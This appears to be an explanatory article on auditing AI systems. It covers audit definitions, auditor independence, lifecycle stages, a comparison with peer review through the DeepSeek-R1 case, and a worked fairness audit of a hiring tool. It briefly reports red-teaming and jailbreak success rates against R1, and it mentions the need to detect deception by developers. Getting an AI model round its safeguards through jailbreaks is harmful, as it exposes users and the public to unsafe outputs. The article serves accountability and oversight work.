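# Industry Best Practice and Independent Auditing as Accountability Mechanisms for AI Systems

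## What an AI audit is and what accountability means

An AI audit systematically examines an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or criteria and reports a conclusion. Auditors examine programs that rank job applicants, clinical software in hospitals, and frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public mostly cannot inspect these systems themselves. An audit gives them justified confidence, which is called assurance.

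Most AI systems reach the public without the outside expert review that scientific work gets before publication, which is largely why interest in audits has grown. People disagree about whether companies, private auditors, governments, or outsiders whom nobody hired should do the checking. Part of the disagreement is over words, because writers use "audit" for quite different activities.

### The four parts of an audit

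The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards used in many industries. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and using it to judge how far an organisation meets a set of criteria. An audit therefore has a subject, criteria, evidence and a reported conclusion.

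In an audit of a program that ranks job applicants, the subject might be the program as one employer used it over one year. The criterion might be that each group's pass rate must be at least four fifths of the most successful group's rate, a rule of thumb that US employment regulators have long used. The evidence is the employer's records, in which 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women passed. The women's pass rate of 28% is only 0.7 times the men's rate of 40%, so the auditor reports that the program failed the criterion at that employer in that year. This audit does not test whether the program picks good workers.

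The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on who picks the criteria. ISO allows the criteria to include laws, published standards, and the audited organisation's own policies, which are easy to meet if they are weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, gives the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before releasing a system. Confirming that claim would be worth little, so the paper recommends that auditors also apply outside standards.

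An audit's evidence is also limited, because an auditor has finite time and money and usually works from samples. The quality of the sampling affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an audit to reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it. This distinguishes an audit from a risk or impact assessment, which is typically internal and need not end in a verdict.

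### Evaluation, verification and assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer workable definitions of four terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. Assessment covers either or both, and an audit is one demanding kind of assessment.

In the hiring example, calculating the ratio of 0.7 is evaluation. If the vendor also advertises that it tested the program on 50,000 past applications before selling it, checking the vendor's logs to see whether it did so is verification. Neither is an audit until someone compares the results with criteria and reports a conclusion.

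Few people keep to these distinctions. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, found that the terms are sometimes used interchangeably and sometimes kept distinct. Its best example is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to bring out bad behaviour. Some red-teaming exercises look for unforeseen harms and need a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach. Others test whether a particular safeguard holds, and may need specialists and a fixed protocol. Both are called red-teaming, but an exercise designed for one purpose can be poor evidence for the other.

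In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, draws a different distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, generates a fact when it measures whether a model has some dangerous capability. It analyses evidence that somebody else assembled when it reviews a risk report that the AI company Anthropic wrote about its own models. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ, and he names *Frontier AI Auditing* among the papers that conflate them. He is probably right about the skills, but an audit still needs both jobs done, even if different organisations do them.

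"Assurance" has two meanings. In the older sense, taken from finance, it is the confidence an audience gets from an audit, and it comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "assurance" for the examination of both a technology and the process that produced it, and keeps "audit" for the examination of the technology alone. It makes this distinction partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact, while the paper favours continuing and possibly voluntary improvement.

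### First, second and third parties

Auditors also differ in their relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation, such as a bank checking a software supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the organisation and those interested parties. ISO classes certification, statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits, so a government inspector counts as a third party.

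Some people who study algorithms use these terms differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), an article on auditing in the European Union, classes any contractor the developer hires as a second party, including the big accounting firms, and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Under ISO's definition, those same accounting firms are third parties. Brundage and colleagues follow ISO and count auditors whom the auditee pays as third parties, but they ask for safeguards on the payment and urge a search for other ways to fund the work.

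The rival usage does reflect that independence comes in degrees, which ISO's labels don't show. Bogen lists practical signs of it: whether the company controls which systems the auditor sees, which questions the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are made public.

### Models, products and organisations

"Auditing an AI system" can mean auditing at least three things: a model, a product or an organisation. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A product combines one or more models with software, filters, instructions and a user interface. An organisation builds or runs the product, and has its own security practices, staff and ways of deciding whether something is safe enough to release.

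A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. The model behind the hiring program might score CVs evenly, but the product might still disadvantage women if the employer sets a filter that rejects anyone with a gap in employment. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole by one of its parts. They want audits to cover the organisation too, partly because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, for instance if someone steals it or the company uses it internally without adequate controls.

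Aviation has long audited whole systems, and still has failures. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added control software to the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. The fault lay in how the parts and the people worked together. Most measurement in AI covers only individual parts. The paper cites a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model, and 3% the full system.

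### The stages of a system's life

AI systems also change over time, so an auditor has to know which stage of a system's life each piece of evidence comes from. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, sets out these stages in its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The stages in the Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* are much the same. The stages, and the people who typically act at each one, are roughly as follows.

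| Stage | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choice of purpose, users and limits | Developer, sometimes with a customer |
| Data | Collection and preparation of training material | Developer and its data suppliers |
| Training | Building a model, or adapting an existing one | Developer |
| Testing before release | Measurement of abilities, faults and safeguards | Developer, and any outside testers it admits |
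| Deployment | Putting the system to work on real people or tasks | Deployer |
| Updates | Changes to the model, the software or its uses; monitoring | Developer and deployer |
| Retirement | Withdrawal of the system | Developer or deployer |

The OECD notes that the phases often repeat and need not follow in sequence, and that an operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. Systems can also change quickly. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that in under a year ChatGPT switched underlying models and then gained the ability to process and generate images. An audit of the first version would have been of little use for assessing the last one.

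The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use. One company can be both, as when an AI laboratory runs its own chatbot. More often, a deployer builds on a model that it did not train and cannot inspect, and it can lose access to that model without warning. This happened to Belo, a financial technology start-up in Argentina, when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. Davis and colleagues report that the cutoff disrupted more than 60 accounts that depended on the model. Belo's only recourse was an online form. A deployer that modifies a model heavily enough may also take on a developer's legal duties under the EU's AI Act, but how much modification this takes is still unclear.

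### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) provides the standard scholarly definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountability" often means little more than openness or good behaviour. Bovens was writing about European government, but AI researchers have adopted his wording almost unchanged.

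Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still often win redress for people, and a ruined reputation can hurt as much as a fine. Consequences only have to be possible, and for Bovens that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

Transparency falls short of this test. Many AI companies publish system cards, which are their own reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. These are useful, but publishing one doesn't oblige the company to answer anyone's questions, and alarming contents need not have any consequences.

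*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) turns Bovens's definition into three phases for AI: the actor informs the forum, the forum deliberates, and the forum imposes consequences. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies the same definition to AI agents, which pursue goals over long periods with little human intervention and which the people behind them may not fully control. Kun (2025) asks in *Can AI be Accountable?* whether the AI itself can be accountable, and complains that too often nobody can question it, let alone sanction it. For auditing, it is more useful to treat the developer and the deployer as the actors, because a company can lose contracts, money or permission to operate.

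Bovens counts audit offices among the possible forums, since they question and judge. He adds that public audit bodies can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce their recommendations. That falls to parliament, which puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency at fault. In the hiring example, the ratio of 0.7 has no consequences for the employer until a regulator opens a case, a customer cancels, or a rejected applicant takes the report to court.

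Goodman (2024) describes the same arrangement as a chain in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration after more than 1,400 public comments. Documentation, disclosure and access to systems make audits and other independent evaluations possible. The results then feed into liability (legal responsibility for harm), regulation and market pressure, which supply the consequences. Manheim and colleagues divide the work similarly, with audits informing practice while regulators determine legal obligations and penalties. A thorough audit can therefore leave a company unaccountable if the report stays in the company's files or reaches only people with no power to act on it.

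### Where AI auditing came from

Bovens traces the word "accountability" to Norman England. In 1085 William I required property holders to declare what they possessed, and royal agents assessed and listed it in the Domesday Books. By the early twelfth century the English crown governed through centralised auditing, with accounts due twice a year. Modern financial auditors also check records for people who did not see the business done, but those people are now investors and the public. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise these auditors. The board sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them for misconduct.

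Auditors examined computer systems well before AI became a common concern. COBIT, a framework of controls for corporate computing, dates at least to the 1990s.

Audits of algorithms for bias became prominent in the late 2010s, and people the companies had not hired did much of the early work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial face-analysis products and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes the loose network of academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators and specialised law firms that had formed by then. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.

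Tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities are more recent. OpenAI had GPT-4 red-teamed before its release in 2023, and that July leading developers promised the White House they would red-team their models. The British and American governments set up institutes that test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But most outside assessment still relies on publicly available information and products. When a developer gives outside assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether anyone publishes the results.

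## Whether an audit can do the work of peer review

When a scientist submits a paper to a journal, the editor sends it to a few specialists, called referees, who report on its strengths and faults. The editor then uses their reports to decide whether to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. Authors can often suggest referees, but the editor chooses them.

Peer review does several jobs, and an audit could take over some of them more easily than others. Reviewers are people whom the author neither picked nor pays, and they know the field well enough to question the methods. The editor can demand changes before deciding whether to publish the paper. Once published, the paper joins a public record, where other scientists can build on it or refute it.

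### Why most AI systems escape peer review

An AI company can release a model without an editor's approval, and it decides which results to report in its own system card. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information of this kind rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the results generalise, both of which referees would normally ask about. Referees would also ask whether the company had softened or withheld bad news, which readers can't tell from what it publishes.

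Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A company that published exactly how it protects a model from theft would help thieves, and its training methods may be worth a great deal to competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, and add that outsiders would need expert judgement to interpret them. Confidential details are poorly suited to a journal because its purpose is to publish.

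An article also describes only the version its authors tested, and the company may change the system within months. Makers of ordinary decision systems have similar reasons for not publishing in journals. The vendor of a program that ranks job applicants may adjust it for each employer and has little to gain from showing competitors how it works.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek's R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Scientific American reprint of an article by a *Nature* reporter. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), on 17 September 2025.

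The paper's main claim is about training. Developers had often taught models to reason by showing them worked examples written by people. DeepSeek instead had an early version, R1-Zero, attempt each question 16 times, used a program to check the final answers, and trained the model to make the successful attempts more likely. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

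In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand". Some of the human-sounding language remains in the published paper, which describes an "aha moment" in training when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Kambhampati still thinks people read too much human thinking into such output.

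The referees also asked about copying. According to press reports in January 2025, researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have made R1 cheaper to develop. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. But DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on web pages, and the DeepSeek-AI Team concedes in the paper's supplement that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI models.

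DeepSeek also tried its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B had no output from OpenAI's reasoning models to learn from. After training with DeepSeek's method, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 contest, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version.

This experiment shows that the method can work without copying, but not that DeepSeek refrained from copying when it built R1, and the company has published only samples of its training data. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, works at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, he says he can't be 100% sure that DeepSeek didn't copy. He was persuaded largely because other laboratories had tried the recipe and found it good enough to make copying unnecessary.

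R1 might also have seen the test questions during training. DeepSeek had removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this filter misses paraphrases, so R1's scores on tests published before 2024 may be inflated. It therefore tested R1 on the 2025 contest, whose questions appeared after training. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 questions. The small drop is good evidence that memorised questions account for little of the score.

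For its safety report, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions on subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. Without DeepSeek's filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time. That rose to 85.9% when DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 30.4% of the jailbreak prompts, though its result includes the effect of any filters OpenAI runs. DeepSeek's filter cut R1's jailbreak figure to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer.

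People who download R1 don't have such a filter unless they build one, and R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. Guo and colleagues nevertheless rate the safety of the model itself as "moderate" and comparable with GPT-4o's. That rating passed peer review, although anyone who reads the supplement can dispute it.

The review also came too late to affect the release. Some of the safety scores date from April 2025, three months after people began downloading the model. The review did not make the data public either. In December 2025 the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it crawls the web. Someone had asked on DeepSeek's public code page for the crawler's name and got no reply.

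Even so, Tunstall called the review "a very welcome precedent", and Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that other firms should do the same. They have a good case, because the published supplement gave the first figure for R1's training cost ($294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model), and *Nature* published the peer review file alongside the paper. But DeepSeek had already given its model away, and a company that sells access to a secret model would have more to lose from this kind of scrutiny.

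### How many errors referees catch

Peer review would be a demanding standard for auditors if referees caught most errors. In experiments they have missed most of them.

Sara Schroter and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2008, using reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They took three reports of randomised trials, removed anything that identified the authors, and planted nine major and five minor errors. There were 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing. On average, reviewers found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

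Journals use more than one referee, which helps, but probably less than one might hope. At the lower figure, each referee misses about 71% of the major errors. If all errors were equally hard to spot and three referees worked independently, together they would miss 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or about 36%. In practice they would miss more, because some errors are harder to spot than others and referees tend to overlook the same hard ones.

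*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, a later paper, cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials of reviewer training, with 616 reviewers, and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews. The individual results varied a lot, so a modest benefit is still possible. In a survey cited in *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, 68% of reviewers thought formal training would help. An extra review against a reporting checklist may help slightly.

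Referees are in an even worse position when an author lies. A referee usually spends a few hours reading a manuscript and mostly has to assume that the experiments took place as described. *Science* published two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-suk, which *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, uses as its example of failure.

The experiments all concern medical research, and referees of AI papers may do better or worse, especially when they can download the model and try it. The experiments also leave out a benefit that is hard to measure, which is that authors who expect hostile readers may fix mistakes before they submit. Still, an auditor who found half the serious faults in an AI system would do better than the typical reviewer in Schroter's experiment.

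### What changes when an auditor does the job

The table compares peer review with the kind of audit that an AI company would typically commission.

| Job | Peer review | Audit of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reviewer | The editor chooses | The company usually chooses |
| Paying the reviewer | Referees mostly work unpaid | The company usually pays |
| Examining the methods | Referees read the manuscript and any data or code the authors supply | Auditors can also run the system, read internal records and interview staff, if the company lets them |
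| Judging against a standard | Referees apply the accepted methods of their field | Auditors apply company claims, laws and standards, many of them new or disputed |
| Demanding changes | The editor can refuse to publish | The auditor can report a failure, but someone else has to act on it |
| Deciding in time | The decision precedes publication, though perhaps not the product's release | The audit can precede release, if a law, contract or company policy requires it |
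| Leaving a public record | The journal publishes the paper and sometimes the referees' reports | The public often gets a summary or a redacted report |
| Letting others check | Anyone with the skill and money can try to repeat the work | Only another auditor with similar access can repeat it |
| Keeping up with changes | The journal reviews one version once | Auditors can come back |

Audits are best at checking methods, because auditors can look at evidence that a manuscript leaves out. In R1's case, an auditor with enough access could have asked for all of the roughly 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, checked which model had produced them, and looked for payments to OpenAI. Laboratory records might also have exposed Hwang. Manheim and colleagues add that auditors should look inside a company because someone who tampers with training data may leave no visible trace in the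 finished model. They point to finance, where outside auditors get comprehensive access to a company and still keep its secrets.

Even with access, auditors can overlook what is in front of them, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, and a company can hide or doctor its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception, and audits at that level are not yet feasible.

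Audits can also fit a product's timetable better. *Nature* published the R1 paper eight months after the model's release. Manheim and colleagues note that OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1 and then o3 in about a year, so at that pace a journal would often be reviewing a model that the company was about to replace. Auditors can examine a model before release and again after a major change. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, whereas a journal article stays in print after the model it describes is outdated.

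An auditor can force a developer to make changes only if a customer, insurer or regulator insists that the developer pass the audit. *Nature* had similar leverage over DeepSeek because DeepSeek wanted to publish there, but the journal could not have stopped anyone from downloading R1.

A commissioned audit is a poor substitute for peer review in how the reviewer is chosen. A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Authors can also look for leniency by sending a rejected paper to a weaker journal, but readers can see which journal published it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public body could also assign the auditors, which would be closer to the way an editor chooses reviewers.

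The public record is the hardest part of peer review for an audit to replace. Much of Tunstall's confidence in R1 came from laboratories unconnected with the review that could try the method themselves. An audit that relies on confidential evidence gives outsiders nothing comparable to repeat, so they have to trust the auditor. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, are public, but readers can't see all the evidence behind them. Auditors could narrow the gap by publishing their test designs and reasoning, even when the evidence has to stay private, and by letting a second auditor repeat the work. Outsiders still couldn't check the result themselves, the way anyone with enough computing power can check R1.

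Auditors also have less established knowledge to judge by than peer reviewers do. Manheim and colleagues argue that outside audits need credible standards, but that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Even a good test becomes less useful once the developer has seen it. They cite FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, where OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers.

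Sending AI systems to journals would not solve this, because referees face the same problem. Kambhampati says that nobody can generally tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it, so a fixed set of questions can't measure reasoning. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a published critic of the R1 paper, asks what standards should apply when large models are presented as scientific achievements. Physicists and chemists mostly know what a sound measurement in their field looks like, but referees and auditors of AI systems are working while the methods are still disputed.

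Whether an audit can replace peer review also depends on what the company is claiming. DeepSeek's claim that trial and error can teach a model to reason is a general one, and it belongs in a journal, where other laboratories can read it and test it on their own models. An auditor is much better placed than a referee to determine whether a hiring program treated women fairly at one employer last year, because the evidence is in that employer's records. No journal would publish those records, and few scientists would want to replicate the finding. A bank that wants to run R1 on its own computers also needs an audit. *Nature*'s referees assessed a research paper, but the bank needs to know how often jailbreaks succeed against its own installation, including any filter it has added.

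## How an audit follows a system from design to retirement

An auditor can start reviewing a system while it is still a proposal and return regularly until its owner switches it off. Researchers, mostly at Google, wrote one of the first detailed methods for doing this to help companies audit themselves.

### Five steps and the documents they produce

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides an internal audit into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any record from development, such as a design document or a test log. A dedicated team of employees conducts the audit before launch.

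| Step | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | The auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment; the product team's requirements and stated principles |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, interview findings, a first failure analysis |
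| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | The auditors' checklist; the engineers' descriptions of the model and its data |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail | Test results; a chart ranking each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan repairs with the engineers | A repair plan, a design history file, a summary report |

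Several of these documents come from older industries. Safety engineers use failure analysis to list the ways a design could go wrong and deal with them before an accident. American medical device makers must keep a design history file, which records how they developed a product and what risks they considered. Raji and colleagues want AI companies to keep one too, partly because engineers often can't trace a model's behaviour to a written requirement.

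The paper works through audits of two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The stakes are low, but the auditors find that the booth may fail people who express themselves differently, including some autistic people, and that 78% of the faces in the training photos are 45 or younger. The company can retrain the model on more varied photos and make the feature opt-in. The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so this audit may lead the company to abandon the project. Abandoning a product is much easier before launch, which is a strong reason to start the audit early.

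Because both products are invented, the paper shows how such an audit would run, but not whether it would change a real company's decisions. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share their employer's interests. They also don't specify how good a result has to be, for example how close two groups' error rates must be. Bogen recommends setting that threshold before the test so that a company can't choose one to fit its result.

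### Auditing along the supply chain

The five steps suit a company that builds a whole product. They are harder to apply to large language models, because one company trains the model and many others build products on it. *Auditing large language models* (2023), by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, therefore proposes three linked audits, all conducted by outside auditors.

A governance audit covers the company that trains the model. The auditor reviews how the company manages risk, who is responsible for failures, and whether it keeps a dated record of its design choices, training data and tests. A model audit comes after training but before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. It might measure the model's performance, its truthfulness, how it handles unexpected input, and how easily an attacker could extract personal data from it. An application audit covers a finished product. The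 auditor checks that the product's purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, then examines how the product affects people before and after launch.

Each audit informs the others. If a model auditor finds that a model performs poorly on Spanish text, the application auditor should check whether a hiring product built on it accepts Spanish CVs. Logs from the hiring product should go back to the model's developer, who can correct the model or its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for using those logs.

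Mökander and colleagues assign discrimination mainly to the application audit, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the law. This makes sense for hiring, since a model has no selection rate until someone uses it to select people. However, they would make only the governance and model audits compulsory, and use application audits more selectively. They also leave out governance audits of companies that build products on other people's models, because there are so many such companies. This is a serious gap in hiring, where the vendor's choices about data and scoring may matter more to an applicant than anything the model's developer did.

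### Grading a system stage by stage

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built a prototype that does cover those choices. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes its four parts, which outside assessors use in turn.

The first part is a responsibility assignment matrix, a grid with stages of the system's life along the top and groups of people down the side: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The assessor fills in how much responsibility each group has at each stage. The second part is an interview protocol with questions for each group. Leaders, for instance, explain which alternatives to AI they considered, and deployers explain how they would know when to go back to an earlier version.

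The assessor then uses a maturity matrix to grade 41 topics, from the system's purpose to its maintenance. Each topic gets one grade for the process people followed and another for the outcome, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. For example, a team that has never thought about monitoring is Lagging. To earn the top grade for outcomes in this area, a team needs regular interviews with users and affected people, and working alerts that staff use regularly. The matrix has no separate stage for retirement, but the protocol asks leaders what would make them shut the system down.

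The last part is a report template with an overall rating from 1 to 4. A 1 means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, a 2 means the system falls below baseline expectations, and a 4 means it meets best practice throughout. If the assessor has enough access, a single Lagging grade limits the system to a 2. A system with 81 top grades and one Lagging grade gets the same overall rating as a system with 82 Lagging grades. This rule is harsh, but it stops a company from making up for a missing shutdown plan with excellent documentation elsewhere. The report also lists every grade, so readers can tell the two systems apart.

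The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. The first was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The researchers interviewed four employees there. One said the project began because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and the designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there. One end-user wanted to know how the tool affected people seeking housing, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some of what they knew had left with them.

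Six specialists in auditing and governance also reviewed the prototype and mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn, though one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

These results are encouraging but modest. The researchers tested their own method, with funding partly from PwC, an accounting firm that sells this kind of service. They did not collect the data, models or performance records of either system, so the half of the matrix that grades outcomes remains largely untested. They also interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Their most useful recommendation is probably that an organisation that can afford only one assessment should do it while people are still deciding whether to build the system, when mistakes are easy to correct and the people who made the decisions are still there.

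### A hiring tool, stage by stage

In an invented example, a developer sells a program that scores CVs for customer-service jobs, using a language model rented from an AI company. A retailer interviews the applicants with the highest scores. An outside auditor follows the program from design to retirement.

| Stage | What the auditor asks for | What would count as a failure | Who must fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
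| Design | The program's purpose, its limits and the alternatives considered | Nobody has defined a good customer-service worker | Developer, with the retailer |
| Data | The source of the training CVs and the mix of people in them | The CVs come almost entirely from men, or the developer had no right to use them | Developer |
| Training | The model version, and what the program learned to predict | The program copies past managers' choices, though the developer advertises that it predicts job performance | Developer |
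| Testing before release | Selection counts for each group, and evidence that high scorers do the job well | One group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's | Developer |
| Deployment | The retailer's settings, staff instructions and complaints procedure | The retailer uses a cutoff that nobody tested | Retailer |
| Updates | A log of changes and the results of monitoring | Someone changed the model or the cutoff without a new test | Whoever made the change; the retailer stops using the scores meanwhile |
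| Retirement | A withdrawal plan and a schedule for keeping or deleting records | One branch still runs the old program, or the retailer deletes records while complaints are open | Retailer and developer |

Before release, the auditor has the developer run the program on past applications from 200 men and 200 women. It selects 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%). The women's rate divided by the men's, which auditors report as the "impact ratio" under New York City's hiring-audit law, is 0.60, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

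The auditor cannot tell from the ratio what went wrong, so they go back to the records from earlier stages. The training record shows that the program gives extra points for warehouse experience. Many of the retailer's past hires had moved to customer service from its warehouses, where most of the staff were men. The developer has no evidence that warehouse work makes people better at customer service, so it removes the points and retrains the program.

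The auditor then tests the new version on 400 different applications, so that the developer can't pass just by tuning the program to the first set. The new version selects 50 of 200 men and 44 of 200 women. The rates are 25% and 22%, and the ratio is 0.88, which passes.

However, women's selection rate rose by four percentage points, while men's fell by five. If men's rate had stayed at 30%, the ratio would have been 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73, and the program would have failed again. The auditor should therefore publish the counts as well as the ratio, and check that the program still picks people who can do the job.

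A sample of 400 is also fairly small. With these counts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.62 to 1.25, so the true ratio could still be well below the threshold. Even with ten times as many applicants, the interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.98. A careful auditor would report that the program passed on this sample, but that the sample can't rule out a substantial disadvantage for women.

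The last column of the table is often the hardest to fill in. The retailer can't retrain the program, and the developer may not know what cutoff the retailer uses. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found this problem when it audited real recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. *Recruiting the right AI*, a summary of the results by the law firm Doyle Clayton, lists unclear and sometimes improper division of responsibilities between recruiters and AI providers among the main concerns. A contract that names who must fix each kind of failure would help, and an auditor can ask to see it at the design stage.

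### When a finding expires

Six months after launch, the AI company withdraws the language model and moves its customers to a newer one. The developer and the retailer have changed nothing, but the program now scores some CVs differently. The auditor repeats the test, and the program selects 56 of 200 men (28%) and 38 of 200 women (19%), a ratio of 0.68. The earlier ratio of 0.88 was correct, but it applied only to the program with the old model.

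*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits of rented models, recommends four routines for organisations in the retailer's position. They should use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and record which version answered each request. When a provider announces that it is withdrawing a model, they should run a new audit rather than leave the matter to the IT department. They should audit the decision itself as well as any amount the model suggests, because bias can move from one to the other. If the hiring program also proposed starting salaries, an auditor who checked only the salaries might miss bias in who gets an interview. Finally, they should record the exact prompt and scoring rules of the audit, so that anyone comparing results can tell whether the model or the test has changed.

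A good audit report would also state its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the finding to hold. For the hiring program, these might be the version of the software and the language model, the cutoff, the type of job and the mix of applicants. The retailer could invalidate the finding without changing the model, for example by interviewing only the top 10% of applicants instead of roughly the top quarter.

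Some events should reopen an audit even if the system has not been updated. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk systems, would let the certifying body suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, or if the original evidence turned out to be wrong or incomplete. A regulator could also change the required threshold. Insurers, regulators and operators would see the certificate's current status, so a company could not keep showing customers an outdated certificate.

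Repeating a full audit after every small change would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings and behaviour that can change at any time. *R-BED* (2026), another proposal, adds scheduled challenges to a system's controls. It describes its schedules as illustrative and the benefit of its monitoring plan as a hypothesis.

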